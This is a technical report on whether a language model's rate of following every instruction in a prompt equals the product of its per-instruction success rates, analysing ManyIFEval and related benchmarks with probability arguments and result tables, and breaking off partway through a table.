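# Does the chance of following every instruction equal the product of the per-instruction success rates?

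## What joint compliance is, and the claim under test

A prompt to a large language model often carries several instructions, such as a length, a layout, and words to use or avoid. Joint compliance means following all of them in the same response. Models do this far less often than they follow any single instruction. Some researchers hold that the chance of following every instruction equals the product of the chances of following each one. If so, a model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time would follow all ten in about 60% of its responses.

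Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, print a typical case from ManyIFEval, their benchmark of writing tasks with up to ten instructions. The prompt asks for a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep and adds five instructions:

- The post must contain exactly two bullet points.
- The letter m must appear at least six times.
- The post must contain at least two placeholders in square brackets.
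- It must run to at least 400 words.
- It must not use the words "reason" or "review".

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, answered with a post that has at least four bullet points, which is enough to fail the prompt. If the post had followed the other four instructions, it would have scored four out of five on per-instruction success and zero on joint compliance. This report examines how those two measures are related.

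### Two ways of scoring a response

In this field, an instruction is one separately checkable requirement, which many papers call a "constraint". A verifier is a program that checks whether a response satisfies one instruction. The verifier for the bullet-point rule counts the lines that start with an asterisk or a hyphen and tests whether the total equals the number in the prompt. It returns pass or fail, with no partial credit.

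Some benchmarks use a second language model as the judge instead. Harada and colleagues scored ManyIFEval both ways. With five instructions, 57.4% of responses met every one according to the verifiers, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o as judge. With ten instructions, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. Using such a judge to test whether the per-instruction success rates multiply would measure the judge's leniency along with the model's compliance, and that leniency grows with the number of instructions.

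Suppose that a benchmark has $m$ prompts with $n$ instructions each. Let $s_i^j$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ satisfies instruction $j$, and 0 if it does not. The joint rate is the share of responses that satisfy everything:

$$\text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}s_i^j$$

The per-instruction rate is the share of individual instructions that the responses satisfy:

$$\text{per-instruction rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_i^j$$

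A sleep post that fails one of its five instructions adds nothing to the first sum and four passes to the second. When each prompt has a single instruction, the two rates are equal. Researchers can also compute a per-instruction rate for one type of instruction, such as using bullet points, by averaging over the prompts that contain it.

Papers use different names for the joint and per-instruction rates. Harada and colleagues call them "prompt-level accuracy" and "instruction-level accuracy". FollowBench, a 2024 benchmark with up to five instructions per prompt, uses "hard satisfaction rate" and "soft satisfaction rate". Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, uses "strict CSR" (sCSR) and "marginal CSR" (mCSR). Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calls the joint rate the "perfect-response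 rate".

The product in the first formula is easy to confuse with the one in the claim under test. The formula multiplies zeros and ones within a single response, and the result is 1 only if every instruction passes. This is a definition, so it holds for any model. The claim under test multiplies *rates*, which are averages over many responses, and it can be false. Vasileva gives the definition and then writes that the joint rate collapses because it is the product of the marginal rates. That doesn't follow from the definition unless the model's failures on different instructions are independent, and she goes on to measure whether they are.

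### Independence and the product

Two instructions are statistically independent when following one does not change the chance of following the other. Then $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the events of following the first and the second instruction.

If a prompt has three instructions and the model follows each one 90% of the time, about 900 of 1,000 responses will meet the first. If the success rates are independent, 90% of those 900 also meet the second, which leaves 810, and 90% of the 810 meet the third, which leaves 729, for a joint rate of 72.9%.

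The three separate rates do not guarantee that result, because the joint rate also depends on how much the failures overlap. Each instruction fails in 100 of the 1,000 responses. If the same 100 responses fail all three instructions, the other 900 follow all three and the joint rate is 90%. If no response fails more than one instruction, 300 responses have a failure and the joint rate is 70%. Per-instruction rates of 90% therefore allow any joint rate from 70% to 90%, and assuming independence gives a value near the bottom of that range.

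With ten instructions at 90% each, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero (every response has exactly one failure) to 90%, a much wider range. The product is 34.9%. Long prompts are therefore a much stronger test of the claim than short ones. With three instructions, a product within a few points of the observed rate is weak evidence, since no arrangement of the failures could have put the rate very far from it. With ten, a match that close would be hard to get by luck.

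### Where the claim came from

The verifiers derive from IFEval, a benchmark that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can check. It became the usual starting point for later work, but it is poorly suited to this question. Its prompts have at most three instructions, and Harada and colleagues point out that the tasks also differ between prompts with different numbers of instructions. If scores are lower with three instructions than with one, harder tasks may be the reason.

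原田 (Harada), 山崎 and colleagues (2025) stated the product claim early and confidently in a paper at the March 2025 annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. The paper, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (roughly, "Estimating the success rate of following multiple instructions in large language models from the success rates of following individual instructions"), introduces ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP, a companion benchmark of Python problems with style rules. It presents the product as an "empirical rule" (経験則) drawn from its results.

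Their worked example has four instructions, two with a success rate of 0.5 and two with 0.9. The rule predicts that the model follows all four with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2025, whereas it would do so about half the time if the hardest instruction alone set the limit. They then checked the rule on combinations of three writing instructions that they had held out, and on the full set of six code-style rules. Their estimates came within about three percentage points of the observed joint rates.

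From this fit 原田 and colleagues inferred that the successes are independent, and they suggested two reasons why they might be. They had removed instructions that contradict each other, which takes away the most obvious source of dependence. They also suggested that only a few instructions bear on any one step of the writing. For example, a model can write a required licence notice at the top of a program and apply a rule about the length of variable names only when it defines a variable. Both reasons are plausible, but they tested neither and left the matter to future work. The product could also fit without independence, because some pairs of instructions may fail together more often than independence predicts and others less often, and these effects can cancel in the joint rate.

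In November 2025, Harada and colleagues published the English paper in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and made a weaker claim. They had expanded the benchmark from 1,000 writing prompts to 2,160, and the set of models from five to ten. They no longer called the product an "empirical rule" and instead listed it among "naive" estimators, as the simplest of three approaches to predicting the joint rate. The other two are a beta-binomial model (which treats the success probability as itself varying at random) and logistic regression. The abstract omits the product and presents a logistic regression that uses only the number of instructions and predicts the joint rate with an error of about 10%.

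Independence also changed from something the data suggested in March to an assumption behind the multiplication in November. Even so, the product of rates measured while the other instructions were present predicted the joint rate on ten-instruction writing tasks as accurately as the regression did. The product of rates measured for each instruction alone did much worse.

Both the Japanese paper and the English one multiply a separate success rate for each instruction, so a prompt of hard instructions and an equally long prompt of easy ones get different predictions. Later authors have described the result more strongly. Eliav credits Harada and colleagues with having fitted a closed-form relationship between prompt-level accuracy and per-instruction accuracy. That sounds like a single equation that converts one average into the other, such as the average rate raised to the number of instructions,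 which neither paper proposes.

Vasileva uses the product to explain the joint rate, whereas the Harada group used it to forecast a number. She argues that failures are nearly independent, and that this is why a mild decline in the per-instruction rate compounds into a steep drop in the joint rate. An explanation needs more support than a forecast because it has to be right about how failures are distributed across responses as well as about the final figure.

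### What depends on the answer

The claim matters first because it could reduce the amount of testing. A developer with 22 instructions can form 231 pairs, 1,540 triples and 646,646 sets of ten. Nobody will test them all, which is why Harada and colleagues wanted a prediction. If the product of separately measured rates holds, 22 measurements are enough to estimate the reliability of any compatible set. 原田 and colleagues had the more ambitious aim of simulating the risk of untried combinations, with legal work under statutes of several thousand articles as the extreme case. The saving shrinks if an instruction's success rate depends on the other instructions in the prompt, because the developer must then measure it inside prompts of the right length.

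If success on each instruction is independent, a model would have to follow each of ten instructions about 99% of the time to follow all ten in 90% of responses. Eliav describes an engineer whose system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) grows to thirty rules, then eighty, then 160. At 99% per rule, independence would give a joint rate of 74% for thirty rules, 45% for eighty and 20% for 160. A team that looked only at the per-rule rate would miss this decline.

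If failures are independent, no instruction makes another harder to follow, so reordering the list or keeping certain instructions apart won't help. Vasileva draws this conclusion and writes that only raising the per-constraint pass rate helps. In her own trials, though, letting the model correct its answer or taking the best of five attempts also helped a little, delaying the collapse by one or two instructions. Asking the model to plan before writing made no difference.

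Other evidence from the same month points the opposite way. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) covers 231 pairs of instructions, of which 15 are logically impossible to satisfy together (for example, a response in valid JSON, a strict data format, cannot also have markdown headings). Some of the pairs that a model could satisfy still fail far more often than their individual success rates predict. For a prompt containing such a pair, the product would overestimate the model's reliability, and a developer could improve joint compliance by rewording or separating the two instructions, even if the model got no better at following either one alone.

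## Four versions of the prediction and three ways it can fail

To predict a joint rate by multiplication, a researcher has to choose which rates to use and how to combine them. Isolated rates are measured with each instruction alone in the prompt, and in-prompt rates are measured with the other instructions present. The product rule multiplies the separate rates for each instruction, while the power rule raises one average rate to the power of the number of instructions. These choices give four predictions, which can differ by more than 30 percentage points for the same model.

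### The four versions

Let $p_i$ be the isolated rate of instruction $i$ and $r_i$ its in-prompt rate, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar r$ be their averages over the $n$ instructions in the prompt.

| Version | Prediction | Conditions that make it exact | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated product | $\prod p_i$ | Rates stay the same in company; successes are independent | Forecasting any compatible set of instructions |
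| Isolated power | $\bar p^{\,n}$ | As above, and all instructions are equally hard | Forecasting from a single average |
| In-prompt product | $\prod r_i$ | Successes are independent | Testing independence |
| In-prompt power | $\bar r^{\,n}$ | Successes are independent; all instructions are equally hard | Checking published averages |

原田 and colleagues wrote out both products and called them Simulation 1 (isolated rates) and Simulation 2 (in-prompt rates). Other authors are less explicit about which rates they multiply. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, study conversations in which a user states up to three format rules over several turns. They reason that if constraints failed independently, a model that satisfies a fraction $q$ of single constraints would pass a task with $k$ constraints with probability about $q^k$. "Single constraints" could mean constraints that stand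 alone in a task, or individual constraints within a longer task.

Measuring success rates in isolation rather than within the combined prompt changes the prediction a lot. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, satisfied 44.3% of the constraints that stood alone and 55.5% of those in two-constraint tasks. Squaring these rates predicts that it would pass 19.6% or 30.8% of the two-constraint tasks. It passed 32.4%, about 13 points above the first prediction and less than two above the second. Across 14 models, Xu and colleagues report an average surplus of 3.0 points for two constraints. The models' pass rates imply a surplus of about 3.4 points with in-prompt rates and 8.2 with isolated rates, so Xu and colleagues most likely used in-prompt rates.

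For prompts with one instruction, all four versions of the prediction must equal the joint rate, so this case is a quick way to check which rates a study used. Vasileva's independence baseline is 26 points below the observed joint rate for these prompts, probably because it uses rates averaged over prompts with one to twelve instructions.

Only the isolated versions can forecast the joint rate for a prompt length that nobody has run, because measuring in-prompt rates for ten instructions requires running ten-instruction prompts, and those runs already show the joint rate. In-prompt rates can still help predict the joint rate for new combinations of the same length. 原田 and colleagues measured in-prompt rates on 60 sets of three instructions and used them to predict GPT-4o's joint rate on 60 held-out sets. They predicted 60.9% and observed 61.9%, while the isolated rates gave a prediction of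 65.2%. If the in-prompt rates and the joint rate come from the same responses, the calculation tests whether the successes are independent and doesn't forecast anything.

The name "power rule" can also mislead, because it suggests a power law. In $\bar p^{\,n}$ the number of instructions is the exponent, so the prediction falls exponentially, and each added instruction multiplies it by the same factor. A power law such as $n^{-2}$ has $n$ in the base and eventually falls much more slowly. At 90% per instruction, the power rule gives 35% for ten instructions, 12% for twenty and 1.5% for forty. A curve proportional to $n^{-2}$ would lose three quarters of its value each time $n$ doubled.

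### Splitting the error into three parts

The isolated power rule makes the most assumptions, so its error contains every way in which the other versions can fail. Let $J$ be the observed joint rate for one set of $n$ instructions over many tasks. The error is then

$$\bar p^{\,n} - J = \underbrace{(\bar p^{\,n} - \bar r^{\,n})}_{\text{change in company}} + \underbrace{(\bar r^{\,n} - \textstyle\prod r_i)}_{\text{unequal difficulty}} + \underbrace{(\textstyle\prod r_i - J)}_{\text{dependence}}$$

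The equation is always true because the intermediate terms cancel. A positive gap makes the prediction too high, and a negative gap makes it too low. Each version of the rule is subject to some of the gaps. The isolated product has no error from unequal difficulty, the in-prompt power has no error from changing rates, and the in-prompt product can be wrong only because of dependence.

### Rates that change in company

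Harada and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's per-instruction success rate on the writing tasks of ManyIFEval was 94% with one instruction and 85% with ten. Raised to the tenth power, 0.94 gives a predicted 54% chance of following all ten instructions, and 0.85 gives 20%. The nine-point drop in the per-instruction rate lowers the prediction by 34 points because it compounds. Each rate is about 10% lower in relative terms, and ten such reductions leave 37% of the original prediction.

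Part of such a gap can come from a change in the mix of instructions. Harada and colleagues also list GPT-4o's isolated rate for each of the 15 instruction types, and the simple average of those rates is 90%, not 94%, so the single-instruction prompts cannot contain all the types in equal numbers. Using 90% would make the prediction for ten instructions 36% and shrink the gap from 34 points to about 17.

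The mix can also hide a decline or turn it into an apparent gain. Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to follow constraints better in pairs than alone, at 55.5% against 44.3%. But Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all of its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. That filter probably excludes the hardest constraints more often when they appear in longer tasks. A clean measurement requires testing the same instruction on the same tasks, once alone and once with others.

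Adding an instruction can change another instruction's success rate without making the two successes dependent. People use the word "interference" for both the change in rate and the dependence. Suppose that adding instruction B lowers the success rate for instruction A from 95% to 80%. If the model now follows A in 80% of the responses that follow B, and in 80% of those that break B, the two successes are independent, even though adding B made A harder to follow. Independent failures within a prompt therefore don't show that instructions have no effect on each other's success rates. Vasileva's advice that no selection or arrangement of instructions will help needs evidence that each instruction's rate stays the same when the other instructions change, as well as evidence that the instructions fail independently.

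### Instructions of unequal difficulty

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the product of $n$ non-negative numbers never exceeds their average raised to the power $n$:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i \le \bar r^{\,n}$$

The two sides are equal only if all the rates are equal. For example, if two instructions have success rates $m+d$ and $m-d$, their average is $m$ and their product is $m^2 - d^2$. The power rule gives $m^2$, which is too high by $d^2$.

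The prompt for a blog post about sleep, with its five instructions, provides a realistic example. GPT-4o's isolated rates for these types of instruction are 0.88 for the number of bullet points, 0.62 for the number of times a letter appears, 0.95 for placeholders, 0.81 for length and 0.95 for forbidden words. Their product is

$$0.88 \times 0.62 \times 0.95 \times 0.81 \times 0.95 \approx 0.40$$

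The average is 0.842, and $0.842^5 \approx 0.42$. Using one average instead of five separate rates raises the prediction by about two percentage points, even though one of the five instructions is much harder than the rest.

When the rates are fairly close together, a good approximation is

$$\prod r_i \approx \bar r^{\,n} \exp\left(-\frac{n\,\sigma^2}{2\,\bar r^{\,2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rates. The relative error therefore grows with the number of instructions. In the sleep example, the product is 6% below the power. With ten instructions in the same proportions, it would be 11% below. Both predictions would be small by then, at 16% and 18%, so the difference would still be about two points.

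The power rule is far less accurate when one instruction is nearly impossible. If a model always follows five instructions and never follows a sixth, its average rate is 83% and the power rule predicts a joint rate of 33%, but the product and the true joint rate are both zero.

The inequality applies to one set of instructions at a time, and it can appear to reverse when a benchmark pools different sets. Suppose that half the prompts contain two instructions that the model follows 90% of the time, and the other half contain two that it follows 50% of the time. The products are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The pooled per-instruction rate is 0.70, and its square is 0.49. If a benchmark used every combination of instructions from its pool equally often, and each instruction kept the same rate in all of them, the average product could not exceed the pooled rate raised to the number of instructions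 per prompt.

### Dependence between instructions

Let $A_i$ be the event that the response follows instruction $i$. Whether or not the instructions are independent, the chain rule of probability gives the joint rate as a product:

$$J = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

The second factor is the chance of following instruction 2 *among the responses that followed instruction 1*, and each later factor adds another condition. The instructions can be taken in any order, regardless of the order in which the model writes. The in-prompt product replaces each conditional probability with that instruction's unconditional in-prompt rate. This makes no difference if the successes are independent.

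*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies the same rule to reasoning in several stages. Each factor is again a stage's success rate when the earlier stages have succeeded. This may differ from its success rate on standalone inputs, because the earlier stages' output may be easier or harder to work with than a typical input.

The range of 70% to 90% for three instructions at 90% each is one case of general limits, which need no assumption about dependence:

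$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)\right) \le J \le \min_i r_i$$

*Odds Law* (2026) derives these limits for problem-solving systems that succeed only if every stage succeeds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of combined AI agents, shows that the upper limit is attainable. One can draw a single random number between 0 and 1 for each response and count instruction $i$ as a success whenever the number is below $r_i$. Each instruction then succeeds at rate $r_i$, and all of them succeed whenever the hardest one does.

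If the model followed each of the sleep prompt's five instructions as often as it did when given that instruction alone, it could follow all five together anywhere from 21% to 62% of the time. The product, 40%, is close to the middle of this range. An observed rate outside the range would prove that at least one instruction's success rate had changed when the instructions were combined, since no pattern of dependence among them could explain it.

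For two instructions, the error from dependence is exactly the covariance of their successes, a measure of how far they vary together:

$$P(A_1 \cap A_2) = r_1 r_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(A_1, A_2)$$

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that failures have the same covariance as successes. If a model follows each of two instructions 90% of the time and the covariance is 0.04, it follows both in 85% of responses and breaks both in 5%. If the two were independent, those rates would be 81% and 1%. Failures that cluster in the same responses therefore raise the joint success rate above the product.

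*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts relations between constraints in a similar way. One constraint "enhances" another if satisfying it raises the other's expected score, "interferes" if it lowers that score, and is neutral if the change is negligible. With pass-or-fail scoring, enhancement is always mutual, although the definitions allow it to go only one way. If the model follows B more often when it follows A, it must also follow A more often when it follows B, because both statements mean that the joint rate exceeds the product of the separate rates. The two changes can still differ in size. With rates of 90% for A and 50% for B and a joint rate of 49%, following B raises the rate for A from 90% to 98%, while following A raises the rate for B only from 50% to 54%.

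With three or more instructions, the product rule can fail even when every pair of instructions is independent. Suppose a model follows all three instructions in a quarter of its responses, only the first in another quarter, only the second in another, and only the third in the last. It then follows each instruction in half of its responses and each pair in a quarter, so every pair is independent. The product rule predicts a joint rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 25%.

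### Prompts that make every instruction harder

Dependence can arise even if no instruction affects another. Some tasks may make every instruction in them harder to follow. Xu and colleagues call this "shared task difficulty" and use it to explain why their models do better than the power rule predicts.

Consider a benchmark with three instructions per prompt. In half the prompts, the model follows each instruction with probability 0.9. In the other half, the probability is 0.5. Successes are independent within any one prompt, so the joint rate is

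$$\frac{0.9^3 + 0.5^3}{2} = \frac{0.729 + 0.125}{2} = 0.427$$

The average per-instruction success rate over the whole benchmark is 0.7, and both in-prompt rules predict $0.7^3 = 0.343$, which is more than eight points too low.

The chain rule shows where the extra successes come from. The chance of following the first instruction is 70%. Of the responses that follow it, 64% are to easy prompts, up from half, so the chance of following the second is 76%. Of the responses that follow both, 76% are to easy prompts, so the chance of following the third is 81%. With ten instructions, the joint rate would be 17.5% and the prediction would be 2.8%.

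Real prompts do not fall into two neat groups. The beta-binomial model lets their difficulty vary continuously. Each prompt has its own success probability $p$, which applies to all its instructions, and $p$ follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$). Averaging $p^n$ over the prompts gives the joint rate:

$$J = E[p^n] = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

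The factor with $i=0$ is the average per-instruction rate, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each later factor is the chance of following one more instruction after following $i$ of them, as in the chain rule. These chances rise towards 1 as $i$ grows.

With $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$, the average rate is again 70%. The joint rate for three instructions is $0.70 \times 0.73 \times 0.75$, or about 38%, compared with 34% under the power rule. For ten instructions, the joint rate is 8.7%, compared with 2.8% under the power rule. The correlation between any two successes in this model is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, or 0.09 here, so even a small pairwise correlation can triple the joint rate on a prompt with ten instructions.

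If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large while the average stays fixed, success rates hardly differ between prompts and the prediction reduces to the power rule. If both are close to zero, the language model follows either all or none of the instructions in almost every prompt, so the joint rate approaches the per-instruction rate.

The beta-binomial cannot produce a joint rate below the power of the average, so it cannot represent negative dependence. Harada and colleagues, who fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to their training prompts, note that it also ignores differences in difficulty between instructions. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same at every prompt length, the per-instruction rate is too, so the beta-binomial cannot represent a rate that falls as instructions are added.

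Shared difficulty can also turn an exponential decline into a true power law. In the beta-binomial model, the joint rate for long prompts falls roughly in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect when a model makes repeated attempts at a problem. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can follow a power law if enough of them have a success rate near zero. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct lacked this tail of very hard problems, and its average did not follow a power law. For instructions, the corresponding tail consists of prompts on which the model almost never fails an instruction, and these account for most of the joint rate as the number of instructions grows.

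### How a wrong assumption can still give the right number

A prediction can be accurate even when several of its assumptions are false, because the gaps can have opposite signs. In the benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the joint rate is 42.7% and the average in-prompt rate is 70%. If the model follows each of the three instructions 75% of the time when it is given alone, the isolated power rule predicts $0.75^3$, or 42.2%, which is only half a point too low. But each instruction's success rate drops five points when the three are combined, which makes the prediction 7.9 points too high. The successes are also dependent because the instructions share the prompt's difficulty, which makes the prediction 8.4 points too low.

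Unequal difficulty and dependence can offset each other in the same way. For example, the two instructions with in-prompt rates of 90% and 50% have a joint rate of 49%. Their average rate is 70%, so the power rule gives 0.7² = 49%, which is exactly right, while the product of the separate rates, 45%, is too low. Someone who compared only the two predictions with the joint rate might conclude that the instructions were independent and equally hard, when they were in fact dependent and unequally hard.

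The in-prompt product is less likely to match the joint rate by coincidence, because it already accounts for changed rates and unequal difficulty. But it can still match if dependences of opposite sign cancel. Suppose that a model follows each of three instructions in 80% of responses. Following the first raises the chance of following the second to 87.5%, but following both lowers the chance of following the third to about 73%. The joint rate is $0.8 \times 0.875 \times 0.731$, or 51.2%, the same as if the instructions were independent. Averaging over many combinations of instructions makes it easier for errors from dependence to cancel, as may have happened in Vasileva's pooled results.

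A prediction that matches the observed joint rate by accident at one prompt length will usually differ from it at another. In the benchmark of easy and hard prompts, for example, if the isolated and in-prompt rates stayed the same with ten instructions, the isolated power rule would predict 5.6%, while the observed joint rate would be 17.5%.

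## ManyIFEval: the fit on writing tasks with up to ten instructions

A good test of the product uses the same tasks with many different numbers of instructions, because two errors can cancel at one number but not at another. To build ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues picked 216 task descriptions by hand from IFEval and combined each with every number of instructions from one to ten, which makes 2,160 prompts. Since the tasks stay the same, harder tasks cannot be the reason if a model does worse with ten instructions than with one. The samples are also much larger than in earlier benchmarks with many instructions per prompt. For example, the part of FollowBench that mixes different kinds of constraint has 17 prompts for each number of instructions.

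### The instructions and the models

The instructions come in 15 types, which fall into six categories. The table gives GPT-4o's isolated rate for each type.

| Category | Types and isolated rates for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Words and letters | Words to include 98%; number of times a word appears 96%; forbidden words 95%; number of times a letter appears 62% |
| Length | Overall length 81%; number of sentences 73%; number of paragraphs 87% |
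| Format | Placeholders 95%; bullet points 88%; title 100% |
| Letter case | All capitals 97%; all lower case 97%; number of words in capitals 87% |
| Beginning and end | Quotation marks around the response 100% |
| Punctuation | No commas 100% |

All six instruction types below 90% involve a count or a length. GPT-4o did much better when it only had to insert a given piece of text or keep to a simple pattern throughout.

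Each type has a verifier, which Harada and colleagues reused unchanged from IFEval. These programs are consistent but can make errors. For example, the bullet-point verifier counts every line that starts with a hyphen, so it would count three bullet points in a response with two bullet points and a dividing line made of hyphens. If such errors affect one instruction at a time, they lower its success rate, and the product can still match the joint rate. But a formatting habit that causes errors in several verifiers on the same response would make failures cluster and raise the joint rate above the product.

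No verifier checks whether the response does the task. A model could follow all ten instructions in a blog post that is poor or isn't about sleep, and the response would still count as a success in the joint rate.

Harada and colleagues tested ten models. Four were available only through their developers' services: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other six have downloadable weights: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Two of the ten, o3-mini and R1, work through a problem in writing before answering. The team ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, so the results have twelve rows.

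All the models except GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose interfaces do not allow it, used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one fixed response, which either follows a given instruction or does not. A success rate of 90% therefore means that the model follows the instruction on nine in ten prompts, rather than in nine in ten attempts at the same prompt. Likewise, independence means that a model breaks one instruction just as often on prompts where it breaks another as on other prompts.

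### What the selection removes

Harada and colleagues dropped ten of IFEval's 25 types of instruction. Some were hard to combine with other instructions, such as writing in a particular language, repeating the prompt or giving two different responses. Others had very low success rates even alone, such as starting a given paragraph with a given word. Harada and colleagues then listed the possible conflicts among the remaining 15 and had a program select only compatible sets.

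Removing conflicting instructions favours the product rule. GPT-4o writes entirely in capitals 97% of the time when asked to, and the rate for lower case is the same. For a prompt that demands both, the product rule predicts a 94% success rate, but the true rate is zero. The rule would fail on a benchmark with many such prompts, but that failure would reveal nothing about the model. Excluding them is therefore reasonable, though the result applies only to compatible instructions.

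Dropping very hard instructions mainly helps the power rule, which greatly overestimates the joint rate when one instruction is nearly impossible. The product rule improves little, because such an instruction brings both the product and the joint rate close to zero.

Kutomanov (2026) raises a broader objection in *Instruction Capacity*, a critique of how researchers measure the load that instructions place on a model. He argues that compatible instructions still interact because they apply to the same text. A length limit, a required number of paragraphs and a ban on commas each restrict the whole response, so every added instruction leaves fewer acceptable ways to follow the others. He also points to the spread in difficulty, from 62% to 100%, and to the removal of very hard instructions. In his view, the number of instructions cannot measure load on such a benchmark, because the task changes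 as the number grows and the score depends on which instructions the designers included.

To avoid this, Kutomanov has models apply word-replacement rules to a meaningless text, where each rule affects only its own words. GPT-4o mini could be given about 37 or 38 such rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly.

His objection does not count against the product rule itself. He calls requirements independent when they apply to separate parts of the response, and he says this does not require their *outcomes* to be statistically independent. Instructions that apply to the same text could still fail independently. But he has a strong case against treating the ManyIFEval result as a general law, since a different choice of 15 instruction types could give different rates and a different fit.

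### Predicting the held-out half

To compare ways of predicting the joint rate, Harada and colleagues split the benchmark into a training set of 1,070 prompts (107 task descriptions) and a test set of 1,090 (109 task descriptions), with each description appearing at all ten prompt lengths. The two sets share no task descriptions and no combinations of five instructions. This is stricter than the earlier test on triples by 原田 and colleagues, who used the same tasks for training and testing.

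The comparison covers six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, both sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each error below is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed joint rates, averaged over the models, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation. An error of 0.21 is 21 percentage points.

| Method | Error with 5 instructions | Error with 10 instructions | Correlation |
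|---|---|---|---|
| Product of isolated rates | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.904 |
| Product of in-prompt rates | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.994 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.974 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.993 |
| Logistic regression on the number and types of instructions | 0.03 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.994 |

Multiplying the success rates measured for each instruction alone is useless for predicting how often a model follows all of them. With ten instructions, the prediction is off by 34 percentage points on average, while the six models' average rate of following all ten is only 19%. Models follow each instruction less often when it appears with others, and multiplying the rates compounds that loss. When the rates are measured in prompts with the same number of instructions, the error falls to two points.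 A logistic regression that uses only the number of instructions predicts equally well, so the good fit doesn't show that multiplying these rates is the right description.

Even so, the isolated product has a high correlation with the observed joint rates, at 0.904. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. It stays the same if you add the same amount to every prediction or multiply every prediction by the same positive number. A forecast that is always 30 points too high can therefore have a perfect correlation of 1.

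A high correlation between the predicted and observed rates is easy to get, because almost any quantity that declines with the number of instructions would correlate well with the observed rate. GPT-4o follows a single instruction 94% of the time, so the predicted rate, $0.94^n$, falls from 94% at one instruction to 54% at ten. The observed rate of following every instruction falls from 94% to 21%. The two series have a correlation above 0.99, even though they are 33 points apart at ten instructions. The correlation across six models is probably lower only because the size of the error differs between them.

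The in-prompt product has smaller errors with ten instructions than with five, even though longer prompts are the harder test. One reason is that three of the six models hardly ever follow all ten instructions. Gemma 2 9B has a joint rate of 4%, Llama 3.1 8B 2% and Gemma 2 2B zero, so any prediction close to zero has a small error. The longer prompts also provide more data on each instruction type, which appears on average in about 71 of the 107 training prompts with ten instructions but in only 36 of those with five.

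With 109 test prompts at each instruction count, sampling noise alone would produce average errors of about three points at five instructions and two at ten, so the in-prompt product could hardly have predicted better. Because of that noise, the test also could not have detected a small systematic error in the product's predictions for any one model.

How new the test combinations are also depends on the number of instructions. Harada and colleagues kept the combinations of five instructions separate, but they do not claim the same for ten, and any two sets of ten types drawn from 15 must share at least five. Conflicts between instructions reduce the choice further. Of the 3,003 ways to choose ten types from 15, 891 would remain if the only conflicts were between capitals and lower case and between overall length and the number of paragraphs. The result with ten instructions is therefore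 a good test of whether the rates multiply, but a weak test of whether they carry over to new combinations.

The isolated product's error is also larger than the models' average rates can explain. If the product was too high for all six models, its predictions for ten instructions averaged about 53%. Raising each model's single-instruction rate to the tenth power gives an average of only 41%, and the product should be no higher than that if the mix of instructions is the same. The most likely explanation is that the ten-instruction prompts contain types that are easier on their own. Length instructions are among the hardest and seem especially prone to conflict, so a large set of compatible instructions may include few of them. In that case, combining instructions lowered the models' success rates on each one even more than a comparison of their average rates suggests.

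### One average rate per model

The estimator comparison leaves out four of the ten models, but Harada and colleagues publish in-prompt and joint rates for all ten, so we can check the in-prompt power rule for each. The table below does this for prompts with ten instructions. The predictions are calculated from published rates, which are rounded to two decimal places, and the ranges in brackets show how far that rounding could move them.

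| Model | In-prompt rate | Predicted joint rate | Observed joint rate | Predicted minus observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 98% | 82% (78–86) | 78% | +4 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 96% | 66% (63–70) | 64% | +2 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 94% | 54% (51–57) | 53% | +1 |
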